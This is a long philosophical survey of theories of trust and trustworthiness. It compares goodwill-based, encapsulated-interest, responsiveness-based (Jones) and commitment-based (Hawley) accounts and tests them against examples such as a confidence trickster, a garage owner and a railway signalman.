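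Cogley's other objection is that hope is too weak for trust. He gives the example of Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband, the American politician John Edwards, had had an affair. Suppose she doesn't ring his aides to check on him, because she wants to keep up a brave face for the children. She hopes that he will be faithful without really believing it. Cogley says that she doesn't trust him. This would count against an account that equated trust with hope, but Jones only compared the two. Optimism normally involves more confidence than hope does, since one can hope to win the lottery without being optimistic about it.

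It may be a mistake to put trust in a single category. Baier said in her Tanner lectures that if trust is a matter of thought, feeling or will, it is all three. It has a special feel, which people notice mostly when they lose it, as when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. It also includes a belief, usually implicit, in other people's goodwill and competence. Jones too became less sure of the contrast between belief and emotion. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) recalls that she had taken belief to be the easy side, but that the more she thought about the emotions, the less she felt she understood belief.

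### The confidence trickster

In 1994 Holton had already raised an objection to accounts based on goodwill. A confidence trickster, he wrote, might "rely on your goodwill without trusting you". Suppose a man goes from door to door collecting money for surgery that nobody needs. He is confident of people's kindness and relies on it, but he doesn't trust them. So relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust.

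Jones's definition requires more than that, so Cogley constructs a case that includes the extra element. Bernard Madoff ran the world's largest Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Cogley imagines him telling a woman that he has raised most of the capital for a wonderful deal but can't go ahead without her. Madoff expects the thought that he is counting on her to move her to invest. If she refused, though, it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. We would expect him to shrug and look for somebody else.

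Cogley tests this case against his own revision of Jones's definition, which replaces optimism with belief. That change matters more than he allows, because requiring optimism might have excluded Madoff from counting as someone who trusts his victims. A competent swindler can't interpret his victims as charitably as Helen interprets Martin. He has to watch them for the first sign of suspicion, which is how people behave towards those they don't trust. But this defence works only for competent swindlers. A cheerful one who took everyone's kindness for granted and missed every warning sign would meet all of Jones's conditions, and it would be just as absurd for him to feel betrayed.

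Holton's solution was the truster's readiness to feel betrayed, but Cogley complains that this doesn't explain why betrayal is the fitting response. Pamela Hieronymi had suggested that the truster focuses on the other person's reasons, somewhat as she would on her own when deciding what to do. In reply, Cogley imagines that the city hires him to ask drivers why they stop at a road junction, and one says she is worried about accidents. If she later pulls out in front of him, he may well be angry, but he would not feel betrayed, even though he was relying on her with her stated reasons in mind. Madoff may also know his victim's reasons very well.

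Cogley thinks the answer lies in what betrayal is. We feel betrayed, according to Cogley, when we think someone has violated an important relationship. People who are merely disappointed can feel just as angry, sad or disgusted as people who feel betrayed, but they don't think this has happened. Good friends not only wish each other well but also have a claim on each other's goodwill, which is why someone whose friend has treated her badly can say "Aren't we friends?" and expect it to count.

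He therefore defines trust as a pair of beliefs. The truster believes that she can count on the other person's goodwill and competence, because the other will respond favourably to her, and that their relationship means he owes her this goodwill. Madoff doesn't trust his victims, because he knows that posing as their friend doesn't entitle him to their goodwill. Elizabeth Edwards knows that her husband owes her his goodwill but isn't sure that she will get it, so she doesn't fully trust him either.

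Trusters can be wrong about what others owe them. A man who cheats on his partner may still trust her to be faithful, and feel betrayed if she isn't. Cogley regards this as real trust, but thinks it is unreasonable because the man lost his claim to her fidelity by cheating.

Cogley thinks that customers don't normally trust their dry cleaner in the sense that interests him, though most people would say that they do. A customer whose new shirt comes back torn will normally feel angry and disappointed, he thinks, but not betrayed. She may well feel betrayed if she and the cleaner have been telling each other their troubles for years, but then she has come to think of him as something like a friend. Cogley leaves open whether doctors and patients have the right kind of relationship for this sort of trust.

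This excludes people whom Baier wanted to include. A soldier who raises a white flag has no relationship with the enemy beyond having fought them. Cogley could say that the soldier only relies on their decency, but if the enemy shoots him, "disappointed" seems the wrong word for what his comrades will feel on his behalf. It is also unclear what goodwill contributes to Cogley's account. Madoff fails to qualify because his victim owes him nothing. If we dropped goodwill and required only that the trusted person owe the truster something, Madoff would still fail, and the soldier might now qualify, because the enemy ought not to shoot him whether or not they wish him well. Hawley's account, on which trust concerns commitments, does roughly this.

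### Trusting someone who dislikes us

The trickster shows that relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust, and it may not be necessary either. A solicitor might detest a client who is rude and pays late, but still prepare his case as carefully as anyone else's because that is how she works. The client could know all this and still trust her with the case. He would then have good reason to feel betrayed if she passed his papers to the other side. Onora O'Neill made a similar point about doctors, whom we may trust simply for their professionalism.

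Friendly feelings can keep people from doing what they are trusted to do. In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett borrows an example from McLeod in which a doctor who is too concerned with being kind may not want to tell a patient how ill he is, although patients trust their doctors to tell them.

We could try to save the goodwill view by allowing, as McLeod does, that a trustee may have goodwill towards whatever the truster has left in her care, and not only towards the truster. Parents can then trust a nanny who dislikes them but adores their daughter. This doesn't explain trust in the solicitor, who may dislike both her client and his case.

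Jones, however, did not mean that a trustee has to like the truster. In 1996 she wrote that someone might show us goodwill because she has friendly feelings towards us, or because she is generally benevolent, honest or conscientious. The solicitor has goodwill in this sense because she is conscientious. According to Bennett, Jones also thought that to trust that we are safe in public places, we need only think that the people around us bear us no malice.

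Jones later severely criticized this broad notion of goodwill. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she complains that if goodwill covers benevolence, honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes "a meaningless catch all". Saying that someone has goodwill then means only that she has some positive motive, which may have nothing to do with the truster. Jones also thinks it is not enough to say, as Baier does, that trust rules out motives compatible with ill will. She gives the example of a bad morning when she snarls at the whole world but still comes through for some of the people counting on her.

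"Meaningless" is a little strong, because even the broad notion of goodwill excludes fear, spite and greed. But the broad notion is only a list of motives, and it doesn't explain why conscientiousness is on the list and fear isn't. If goodwill means friendliness, the theory is wrong about the solicitor. Broadening goodwill to include any respectable motive corrects this, but only because Jones put conscientiousness on the list.

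McLeod proposed replacing goodwill with moral integrity. On her view, we count on the trustee to do what she thinks is right and assume that her values are similar enough to ours. This explains how we can trust a doctor who gives us bad news. It also explains trust in strangers, because we can assume that a passer-by is committed to common decency without assuming that he cares about us. Bennett objects that we often trust people without judging their morals at all, as when we trust a colleague to do a good job. Theories like McLeod's and Jones's can still allow for some trust among criminals because, as Bennett points out, the truster only has to see some moral quality in the trustee. For example, one embezzler can admire another's loyalty while they falsify the accounts together.

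Jones eventually found that all the motives on her list can lead a person to treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. She based her later account on this shared feature.

### Hardin's encapsulated interest

If conscientiousness is an acceptable motive, self-interest might be too. Russell Hardin thought it was, and that it was the usual one. On his view, we trust someone in some matter when we believe it is in her interest to take our interests into account, typically because she wants the relationship to continue. He wrote, "Your trust is your expectation that my interest encapsulate yours."

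Suppose a woman has taken her car to the same garage for fifteen years. The owner could charge her for a new exhaust she doesn't need, but if she found out, she would go elsewhere and tell her neighbours. Her interest in an honest bill has therefore become one of his own, though he doesn't have to take up all her other interests. As Jones observes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, someone in his position would endanger the relationship more by meddling in matters that weren't his business than by ignoring them.

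Hardin's view explains why people are warier of a garage beside a motorway, where most customers come only once, and why trust often grows with repeated dealings. On his view, the customer also knows what evidence to look for, and she can find most of it without knowing anything about the owner's character. This fits Hardin's claim that only evidence of trustworthiness can make trust rational, and that the good trust might do does not justify it.

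Jones criticises Hardin using one of his own examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant called Trifonov use army funds for their private profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Hardin can easily explain this, because the relationship had no future and Trifonov no longer had any interest in protecting the officer. Jones thinks it also shows that, even while the arrangement was working, Trifonov was never responsive to the fact that the officer was counting on him. He kept track of the officer's expectations because meeting them was profitable. She says much the same about people who act from fear. They closely follow what someone expects of them only to avoid punishment, and once the threat has gone they no longer have a reason to meet those expectations.

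Hardin's theory therefore predicts Trifonov's behaviour rather well, but whether the officer had trusted him is still in dispute, and depends on what the officer was counting on. If he was counting only on the merchant's greed, he miscalculated and should be annoyed with himself. It makes sense for him to feel betrayed only if he took Trifonov for a friend, or at least for a man who pays his debts. Baier and Jones would say that the officer trusted Trifonov only in this second case, and that in the first he merely relied on him.

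In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod discusses a sexist employer who treats the women working for him well only because he fears legal penalties. Hardin need not call this employer trustworthy, since the employer would happily fire the women if he could. McLeod then changes the case so that the employer wants to keep them, mainly because he likes to daydream about having sex with them. He now has an interest in continuing the relationship, so he will look after enough of their interests to stop them from leaving. McLeod thinks this makes him trustworthy on Hardin's account, when he clearly isn't. Hardin might reply that the women also have an interest in their employer's respect, and that he hasn't taken up this interest. But the employer can keep them without respecting them, as long as they don't know what he is thinking, so his wish to continue the relationship gives him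 no reason to respect them.

Baier's test for decent trust separates this employer from the garage owner. If the women learned why the employer wanted to keep them, they would probably leave. If the customer learned that the garage owner charged her fairly because he wanted her to come back, she would probably say she had always assumed so. Their dealings are not corrupt, but Baier still would not call it trust if the customer relied only on his wish for her business, because he could have that wish and still bear her ill will. The customer may never have asked herself whether she was relying on his interest or his honesty, but the difference would begin to matter if she brought the car in one last time when the garage was about to close for good.

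## Jones on responding to being counted on

In Jones's later account, trustworthiness consists only of competence and responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. For example, the owner of a garage that is about to close no longer needs his customer's business. If he still does her last repair properly, it may be because he knows she is depending on him for a safe car. Jones developed this account in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of the paper she published in 2012 as *Trustworthiness*.

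Philosophers had been testing accounts of trust against their intuitions about cases, such as whether relying on someone's fear counts as trusting them. Their intuitions differed, and the disagreement seemed likely to continue because nobody had a principled way to decide whose to take seriously. Jones thought they would have a better basis for choosing between accounts if they also asked what makes a person trustworthy and why people need a word for that.

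### Fit

Jones thinks it is fitting to trust the trustworthy in the same sense that it is fitting to fear what is dangerous. Fitting trust represents the trustee as having a property she really has. This limits which accounts of trust and trustworthiness can be combined. Suppose trusting someone means counting on her integrity, but being trustworthy requires only a high probability of doing the job. Then a truster could be wrong about the integrity of someone who was perfectly trustworthy. If instead trustworthiness requires integrity and trust is only a prediction of good results, trusters will recognise only that trustworthy people are reliable.

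Trust can fit the person trusted without being justified. If a father chose a childminder at random from the phone book and she happened to be excellent, his trust would fit her, but he would have had no good reason for it. Unlike Hardin, Jones leaves open whether we can be justified in trusting people who are not yet trustworthy, in the hope that our trust will make them trustworthy.

### Why we need a separate word

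Jones says we need these concepts because human beings are finite, reflective and social. We can build an embankment against a river, but the river can't anticipate what we will do. A dog can anticipate others up to a point, since it can tell when another dog is about to attack and adjust its behaviour. People can also take into account that somebody else's plans depend on them.

In Jones's sense, people count on something when they build into their plans an expectation that will leave them worse off if it turns out to be false. They can count on a bus in this way. But a person can realise that someone is counting on her and act differently because of it, and others can then count on her to do that. Not all dealings between people involve this further kind of counting on. Share traders try to guess what other traders will do, knowing that the others are guessing too, but they don't expect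 a rival to keep his shares to avoid hurting them.

"Reliance" and "reliability" apply to rivers and buses as well as people, so Jones thinks we need "trust" and "trustworthiness" for the further possibility that someone responds to being counted on. She uses this point against the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who called people trustworthy if they are likely enough to benefit us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. On his account, any motive will do, including fear, vanity or habit. Jones objects that people who are trustworthy in this sense have nothing else in common, so the category explains nothing and doesn't show us how to encourage trustworthiness. This is a little unfair, since a bank can use past repayments to predict who will repay a loan, and can encourage repayment, without knowing anyone's motives. But the bank can call such borrowers reliable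 and keep "trustworthy" for people who respond to being counted on.

### The definition

On Jones's definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and, if A counted on her there, would take this as "a compelling reason for acting as counted on". Suppose B is Nadia, a hospital statistician, and A is Tom, a doctor who needs someone to check his figures before he submits a paper.

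Besides being good at statistics, Nadia must be able to tell when Tom is counting on her, and roughly what for, as *From Trust to Trustworthiness* makes clear. A statistician who rewrote Tom's paper because she wrongly thought he was depending on her would be meddling, and one who never noticed when people were depending on her would keep letting them down. Jones adds that it can be hard to be trustworthy toward someone from a very different culture, because one may be willing to respond but not know when or how.

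Other reasons can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. Nadia may leave Tom's figures undone if her son breaks his arm. A trustworthy person either does what she is counted on to do or has a good excuse. Jones accepts that this standard is vague and that people will disagree about particular cases. An untrustworthy colleague can always claim that something more urgent came up, and people may not believe a trustworthy colleague when this is true.

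The words "as counted on" were missing from Jones's draft, which had only "for action". That wording would include a statistician who took Tom's dependence on her as a compelling reason to complain to his head of department. The published wording requires her to treat it as a reason to check the figures, as Tom is counting on her to do.

The definition concerns what Nadia *would* do, because someone can be trustworthy even if no one has ever counted on her. Jones applies this to Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by his walks. She thinks Kant probably was trustworthy about the time, because he was obliging and would have taken their dependence as a reason if he had known of it. But while he didn't know, his walks showed only that he was regular. If he found out and kept to his hours partly for their sake, the same walks could come to express his trustworthiness. And if the neighbours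 learned that he knew, they could begin to count on him to respond to them.

Trustworthiness is also relative to a person and a domain. Nadia might check Tom's figures but not those of a colleague who once took credit for her work, and she might be hopeless at organising a leaving party. Jones prefers to speak of domains rather than single actions because even ordinary trustworthiness covers a range of actions. Tom, for instance, may not know exactly which checks he needs.

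### What takes the place of goodwill

The definition leaves open why Nadia would respond. She may like Tom, or she may be conscientious about her work. Jones calls such facts about a person "background reason-enabling conditions", which explain why someone treats a consideration as a reason. Different conditions can enable the same reason. Jones adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which members of a college admissions committee agree to favour applicants whose families have ties to the college. One member does so because it helps with fundraising, another because she thinks the college has made an implicit promise to its alumni, and a third because the committee needs some shared basis for its decisions. Other conditions stop people from treating something as a reason, as when an official distributing famine relief ignores that one of the applicants is her daughter.

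This gives Jones a principle for her earlier list of acceptable motives. Affection and conscientiousness can both lead someone to treat another person's dependence as a reason to act, but fear and self-interest can't, because people who act from them stop responding once they have nothing left to fear or gain, as the merchant Trifonov did.

Jones can also explain why goodwill seemed necessary. Treating someone's dependence as a reason to act is itself a way of showing her some goodwill, and Jones thinks the mistake was to look for a separate feeling behind it. Her account gives reason for hope about life in large cities, where people often deal with strangers whose values they don't share and whom they will never meet again. Trustworthiness would be rare there if it required affection, shared values or a continuing relationship, but on Jones's account the fact that someone is counting on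 us can sometimes be enough by itself.

### Being trustworthy and showing it

Suppose Nadia works with her door shut and answers requests with "I'll see". In meetings she keeps quiet even when she has spotted a mistake on Tom's slide. If he left his figures with her, she would check them the same afternoon and do it well, but nothing she does gives him reason to think so. He takes them to a friendlier colleague, who misses an error. By Jones's definition Nadia is trustworthy, but her trustworthiness has helped neither of them. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, point out that people like Tom must guess whom to trust or manage alone, while people like Nadia miss the credit and respect that come with being trusted.

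Jones therefore adds a more demanding notion, which she calls rich trustworthiness. Nadia is richly trustworthy with respect to Tom if there are at least some areas in which she is competent and would respond to his counting on her, and she is willing and able to signal to him reliably which areas those are. Without the requirement that there be some such areas, someone who reliably signaled that nobody should count on him for anything would qualify.

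Nadia can't solve the problem by saying "You can trust me" because, as Baier pointed out, Tom would need grounds for believing her. Jones thinks she has to do something that anticipates what he might want to count on her for, such as sending him a note about the slide. She also has to understand what her behaviour already conveys. People send signals whether they want to or not, because others share assumptions about what a job title or a shut door means. Someone who knows this can correct a misleading impression. If prejudice keeps Tom away however helpful she is, the fault is his, and Jones regards his failure to recognise her trustworthiness as a form of disrespect.

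Rich trustworthiness also involves knowing one's limits. If Nadia let Tom think she could check his genetics when she could check only his statistics, it would be worse than if she had signalled nothing. People often misjudge their own abilities, so Jones suggests that friends can help, and that certification boards can correct a professional's view of herself and tell strangers what she can do.

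Alfano and Huijts extend the definition in two ways. They define *global* rich trustworthiness as a person's disposition towards people in general. Since nobody could be trustworthy towards everyone, it comes in degrees, which depend on whom the person responds to, in what areas, and how compelling she finds their dependence. They also define rich *trustingness* as a truster's willingness to count on others and to signal where she would do so. Even a thoroughly trustworthy entrepreneur may make no progress until she finds investors ready to trust her. A truster with no reputation can start by depending on people in small ways, which shows others that she is willing to trust and lets her learn what they are like.

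They recommend that trustees be open about how they reason, so that others can see which considerations they find compelling, and that they get someone others already trust to vouch for them. They argue that if Tom trusts a colleague in some matter, and she trusts Nadia in it, Tom has at least some reason to trust Nadia, because someone competent in a field tends to be a good judge of others' competence, and a colleague who cares that Tom is depending on her is unlikely to send him to someone she expects to betray him. This is plausible for competence. But on Jones's definition Nadia may be responsive to one person and not to another, and the colleague may be able to count on her only because they have been friends for ten years, so a careful colleague would have to tell Tom whether Nadia would respond to him in the same way.

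### How relying on someone can change them

Alfano and Huijts count concern for reputation among the motives besides goodwill that can make people responsive. A similar motive was already central to Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), which argues that relying on people can give them a motive to prove reliable. Most people want others to think well of them. Suppose a café owner gives a new waiter the keys and asks him to lock up. This shows him that she thinks well of him, more convincingly than praise would, because she has something to lose. He can keep her good opinion by locking up properly. He doesn't have to be loyal or virtuous to want that, and she doesn't need evidence that he is.

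In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) makes this effect part of what trust is. To trust someone in Pettit's rich sense is to rely on him and let him see it, expecting that this will give him more reason and motive to prove reliable. The owner may expect this because she thinks the waiter is trustworthy, or wants esteem, or both. Pettit's account excludes some of what Baier counted as trust, since a trustee who never notices that anyone is relying on him can't get an extra motive from it.

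According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victoria McGeer objected that the desire for esteem is not a dependable basis for trust, because it stops working once trustees see that the truster is using it to influence them. Jones worries instead that wanting someone's good opinion is only loosely connected with doing what she is counting on us to do. If the waiter forgets to lock the back door, he can protect the owner's opinion of him by going back to lock it or by blaming the cleaner. Jones thinks the desire for esteem works indirectly, if at all. We tend to like people who seem to like us, and liking them makes us responsive to their dependence, though the effect soon fades if we suspect they are exploiting it. Pettit could fairly reply that people often enjoy a compliment even when they know it is meant to encourage them. The owner may also really think well of the waiter, in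 which case there is no trick to discover.

McGeer and Pettit later described another mechanism in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). In their view, how well someone can respond to other people's reliance depends partly on how others treat him. The waiter may never have been in charge of anything before. Once he has the keys, he starts to notice the gas and the back window, and to think about what would happen to the owner if he forgot them. Jones draws on McGeer's earlier version of this idea, in which people who trust us present us with a hopeful picture of ourselves as competent and responsive, and we begin to live up to it.

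It may be hard to tell which mechanism is at work in the café. Their effects would differ if the waiter were leaving the country the next morning and the owner could never find out whether he had checked the gas. A wish for her good opinion would then give him little reason to check it, but if he had learned to take her dependence seriously, he would have the same reason as before. The mechanisms also fare differently on Baier's test of whether trust would survive full disclosure. The owner can say openly, "I'm giving you the keys because I think you'll grow into it", and this may even help. Saying "I'm giving you the keys because you like being admired" is less likely to help. However, a desire for esteem can work on the first evening, before the waiter has had time to grow into the role.

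Jones's definition concerns what someone would do if others counted on her, which causes a difficulty if trust can change people. A waiter might be unresponsive now but become responsive the moment the owner gave him the keys. Taken literally, the definition makes him trustworthy already, although it would be more natural to say that the owner's trust made him so. Jones could restrict the definition to the disposition he has before anyone counts on him. The difficulty doesn't arise when the change takes months, since for most of that time he would not yet respond as he should.

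Jones thinks that most people need only a little help to become trustworthy. In many areas they are "almost trustworthy" because they already see other people's dependence as a reason to act, but don't give it enough weight against the other things they care about. An employer can help by reducing those conflicts. For example, a waiter who would miss the last bus if he stayed to check the windows may become trustworthy once the café closes ten minutes earlier.

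### Duty without responsiveness

The definition is harder to apply to people who act out of duty, but Jones can include most of them. A conscientious nurse looks after her patients because it is her job, but part of being a conscientious nurse is caring that they depend on her. She needn't think the words "they are counting on me", which Jones treats as a summary of many thoughts, including "I can't let them down" and even, given the right background, "it's what I always do". Baier had excluded people who act only from dependable habits, but Jones allows for habits of trustworthiness, since a trustworthy person may need to remember why she keeps to her routine only when she is tempted to break it.

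Suppose a railway signalman follows the rules because they are the rules. He does not act from fear, since he would do his duty even if nobody could check. But he would set the signals just as carefully if he knew the trains were empty, and the passengers' dependence on him is no part of his reason for acting. On Jones's definition, he is therefore not trustworthy with respect to the passengers.

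Jones might answer that the signalman's limits would show in situations the rules don't cover. If a passenger were stranded on the platform at night, he might see no reason to help. That is a good reason to deny that he is trustworthy with stranded passengers, but not that he is trustworthy with signals. If he went to sleep on duty and caused a crash, the passengers could reasonably feel betrayed, and it would be odd to tell them that they had only relied on him. According to Shemmer, one question dividing accounts of trustworthiness is whether a trustee's motive has to come from realising that she is trusted. The signalman's case suggests that it doesn't always have to. He is not a problem for Hawley's account, because he has a commitment to set the signals and he meets it.

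### Unwelcome trust

Tom might start leaving all his papers with Nadia, assuming that she will give up her evenings to check them, though she has never offered to. Jones's account doesn't put Nadia in the wrong if she refuses, because it defines what it takes to be trustworthy, not when one ought to be. For the purposes of her argument, Jones is neutral about whether somebody's counting on us is a reason to act, though her own view is that it only sometimes is. If Nadia refuses, she isn't trustworthy with respect to Tom in the matter of free evening work, and she need not be ashamed of that. But a richly trustworthy person would tell Tom that he had misjudged what he could count on her for, so that he could make other plans.

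Clark (2024), writing about trust in business, ties trustworthiness more closely to what the trustee has done. In Clark's view, to be trustworthy when others rely on her, a person must be responsive to the obligation that arises when she offers her reliability as a reason. That would explain why Tom has no claim on evenings that Nadia never offered. But if her predecessor had always worked in the evenings and Nadia had never mentioned that she wouldn't, it would be harder to say what she had offered. On Jones's account of signals, her silence might well have been a signal to Tom that he could count on her.

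### Being counted on to do wrong

Jones accepts that, by her definition, a getaway driver is trustworthy with respect to the bank robbers who count on him if he is good at driving and takes their dependence on him as a compelling reason to wait outside. But she thinks that trustworthiness cannot be elicited in the service of ends one actively disvalues, so a driver who had always hated robbery would probably not respond to their dependence at all.

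On Jones's account, the friend in Faulkner's example who refuses to hand over the car keys need not be untrustworthy. He can treat the fact that the man is counting on him as a compelling reason to hand them over and still refuse, because the harm the man is about to do can outweigh that reason. But the refusal is not itself an act of trustworthiness, although Faulkner thought it was.

Jones rejects the defence that trustworthiness is a virtue that people sometimes misuse, as they misuse courage. Someone with the virtue of honesty may have to lie for justice, but it makes no sense to say that *honesty* required her to lie. Trustworthiness, however, can require someone to let down a person who is counting on her. Jones imagines a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal enemy. The liberation army is counting on the spy to stop the genocide and the enemy is counting on the spy to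 advance it, so the spy can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other.

Loyalty seems to have the same problem, but Jones thinks a loyal person can escape it by withdrawing from one of her commitments, since she can't be disloyal to a cause she has given up. The spy can't escape this way. A trustworthy person responds to a reason that comes from other people's expectations, and the enemy will go on expecting the spy's help whatever the spy decides.

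## Hawley: trust and distrust as attitudes to commitments

Katherine Hawley's account, unlike Jones's, counts the dutiful signalman as trustworthy, because she thought it mattered whether a trustee met his commitments, not why. She reached this view in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) by asking what distrust is, and built a theory of trustworthiness on it in her book *How to be trustworthy* (2019).

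### The argument from distrust

Hawley began from the premise that an account of trust should also explain distrust, which is only one of the ways in which trust can be missing. In *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (2016), she illustrates this with her neighbour, who isn't a philosopher and has never offered to write Hawley's chapter for her. Hawley neither trusts nor distrusts her to write it. If the neighbour offers to look after the garden and Hawley doesn't know what she is like in such matters, then either trust or distrust is appropriate, but Hawley can't tell which. Hawley's lack of trust amounts to distrust only in a third case, where the neighbour promises to turn off her music at midnight and Hawley knows from bitter experience that she never keeps such promises.

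The next premise is that distrust is more than not relying on someone. Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne, and if they surprised her with some, she would have nothing to apologise for. But someone who finds out that she has wrongly distrusted a colleague should feel remorse, and may need to ask for forgiveness. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) describes a person who enjoys bringing snacks to staff meetings. She doesn't want her colleagues to count on her for snacks, but she would be hurt if they thought her untrustworthy about them. She would like them neither to trust nor to distrust her to bring snacks, which makes sense only if it is possible to do neither.

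Hawley then argued that accounts based on motives wrongly count some cases as distrust. On the obvious extension of Hardin's view, I distrust you when I don't rely on you and think badly of your motives towards me. Hawley's counterexample, as Jonathan Tallant explains in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, is an honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she hasn't committed. Hawley can't rely on this enemy for help and knows that the enemy wishes her ill. But she need not distrust the enemy, who is honest and acts openly.

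The same case is awkward for anyone who explains trust by goodwill. They could reply that we distrust only people we expect to show their ill will in underhand ways. That seems true, but the reply then depends on the word "underhand". Hawley would start to distrust her enemy if she suspected the enemy of forging evidence, which even an enemy in a legal dispute is committed not to do.

### The colleague's lunch

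Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and you plan to eat what she leaves. One day she is hungrier than usual and finishes it. You may be disappointed, but she doesn't owe you an apology, and it would be odd to feel betrayed. This is true even if she is fond of you and has always been glad to see the food eaten.

Now suppose she told you on Monday that she would bring you lunch on Friday. On Friday she brings the usual amount and eats it all herself. You are as hungry as before, but now she owes you an apology. The promise also makes distrust possible. If you pack a sandwich because you remember that she forgot the last two times, you distrust her about lunch. Packing one before she had promised anything would have shown only that you couldn't count on her misjudging how much to bring.

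Hawley concluded that commitment makes the difference, and she defined both attitudes by it:

- A trusts B to do something if A believes that B is committed to doing it and relies on B to meet the commitment.
- A distrusts B to do something if A believes that B is committed to doing it but doesn't rely on B to meet the commitment.

Both definitions require the belief that there is a commitment, so someone without that belief neither trusts nor distrusts. This explains the champagne and snacks examples, and also why feeling betrayed can be fitting when nothing has gone wrong for the truster. Kelsall, writing in the *Journal of Value Inquiry* in 2024, imagines that Joanne tells Sally's secret to Arabella, who dies in a car accident on her way to spread it. Nobody else learns the secret, but Joanne has still betrayed Sally. On Hawley's account, this is because Joanne broke her commitment to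 keep quiet.

The confidence trickster seems to be a counterexample here too. If he persuades someone to promise him $1,000, supposedly to release an inheritance, and relies on her to keep her promise, he appears to meet Hawley's definition of trust. Hawley replied that the trickster doesn't believe his victim has a genuine commitment, and relies instead on her mistaken belief that she has one. D'Cruz thinks this is a good reply. It also implies that a trickster who sincerely believed that people must keep even the promises they were tricked into would count as trusting his victims. That may be right, since he might also be indignant when they stopped the payment.

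### Getting the relationship wrong

We can trust someone we should have distrusted, or distrust someone we should have trusted, and we can also be wrong about whether either attitude is called for. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of trusting a colleague to remind her when a meeting is, and being cross when the colleague doesn't. Hawley is at fault, because her colleague never took on the job of reminding her. A reminder would have shown that the colleague was kind, not that she was trustworthy. Hawley thought that such mismatched expectations, perhaps between people from different cultures, are one way distrust can flourish.

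We can also expect too little of people. When a friend promises to meet Hawley for coffee, Hawley could simply estimate how likely the friend is to turn up, as she might with a bus, and be pleased or disappointed accordingly. Hawley says this would fail to treat her friend as a mature adult, whereas distrusting her would at least take her promise seriously. That is why "I'm not angry, I'm just disappointed" is painful to hear. A neighbour's dowdy jacket is different, because she doesn't owe anyone smart clothes, and treating her taste as a breach of trust would be presumptuous.

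Hawley's hardest case is set in the Wild West, where there is some law and order in town but, as everyone knows, none in the desert. Two armed strangers meet in the desert. Each can try to predict whether the other will shoot, but Hawley says that neither should trust or distrust the other to hold fire, because neither has promised anything, even implicitly. A stranger who shoots has many vices, but he isn't untrustworthy for shooting. Hawley accepts that he still has an obligation not to shoot, and uses this to show that an obligation isn't enough for trust. Baier's soldier with the white flag is better placed than the strangers, because both armies understand what the flag means.

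### What counts as a commitment

Hawley used "commitment" very broadly. People can take commitments on or have them by default, and their roles and circumstances can give them commitments they don't want. The University of St Andrews, where Hawley taught, gives the example of a best friend who has never said she will help in difficult times. Because of her place in your life, you would still be right to feel betrayed if she didn't. A doctor has a commitment to look after a patient's health but not to prescribe the opioids the patient asks for, so the patient would be wrong to distrust him for suggesting something else.

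The commitment need not be made to the truster. In another of Hawley's cases, your daughter's friend promises her, not you, to stay until the end of a party and drive her home. You drink several glasses of wine, so you can't fetch your daughter yourself. Hawley says you trust the friend to keep her promise.

Speaking also creates commitments. If you ask whether there is any beer in the fridge and I say yes, I have committed myself to telling the truth, though I never said I would. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley treats an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks in the same act.

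A commitment in this sense differs from an intention. The colleague who promised lunch is still committed to bringing it even if she decided on Wednesday not to. Conversely, someone may firmly intend to bring you lunch without being committed to it, if she has kept the plan to herself.

### Trustworthiness and saying no

Hawley's account of trustworthiness follows from these definitions. If trusting people means relying on them to meet their commitments, then trustworthy people are those who don't leave commitments unfulfilled. They can manage this by doing what they have committed to do, or by avoiding commitments they won't be able to meet.

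On Hawley's account, a person can be untrustworthy without being dishonest or unkind. She described someone very nice who can't say no, takes on too much and then misses deadlines or stays up late doing slapdash work. She also described an equally nice man who overestimates his skills. Hawley suspected that many of us are untrustworthy in these ways far more often than through deliberate dishonesty, and she gave as examples her own unanswered emails and the book on trustworthiness she was supposed to be writing. She found a similar distinction in Meena Krishnamurthy's work on Martin Luther King Jr., who distrusted both determined racists and white moderates who meant well but achieved little.

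A trustworthy person must therefore sometimes refuse. Suppose a translator has two contracts due on Friday, and a friend asks her to translate a long letter by then. If she agrees because she is fond of him, she will probably let somebody down. Refusing may disappoint him, but it isn't untrustworthy, since she hadn't committed to translating the letter. For Hawley, she should take on a commitment only if she sincerely means to keep it and is competent to do so. Goodwill doesn't help her judge whether she can meet the deadline, and it may even lead her to agree.

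One could take this advice too far. A hermit with no commitments leaves none unfulfilled, and so does someone who only ever offers to "try" to meet a deadline. Hawley called such over-caution a "clean-hands" vice. According to the University of St Andrews' *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), she holds that too many commitments can make us untrustworthy, but too few can make us bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens, and nothing guarantees a clean conscience. Hawley therefore sees trustworthiness as only one of the things we want from people. Jones instead dealt with the hermit by adding a richer kind of trustworthiness that requires people to signal where others can count on them.

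Hawley also pointed out that people in difficult circumstances find it harder to be trustworthy. A parent with a sick child and an unreliable car can't safely promise to be anywhere at nine. If she promises, she may break her word, and if she doesn't, she may lose the job. She would be more trustworthy, in Hawley's sense, if she had more money, and it seems harsh to blame her character for the difference.

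### Turning down an offer without distrust

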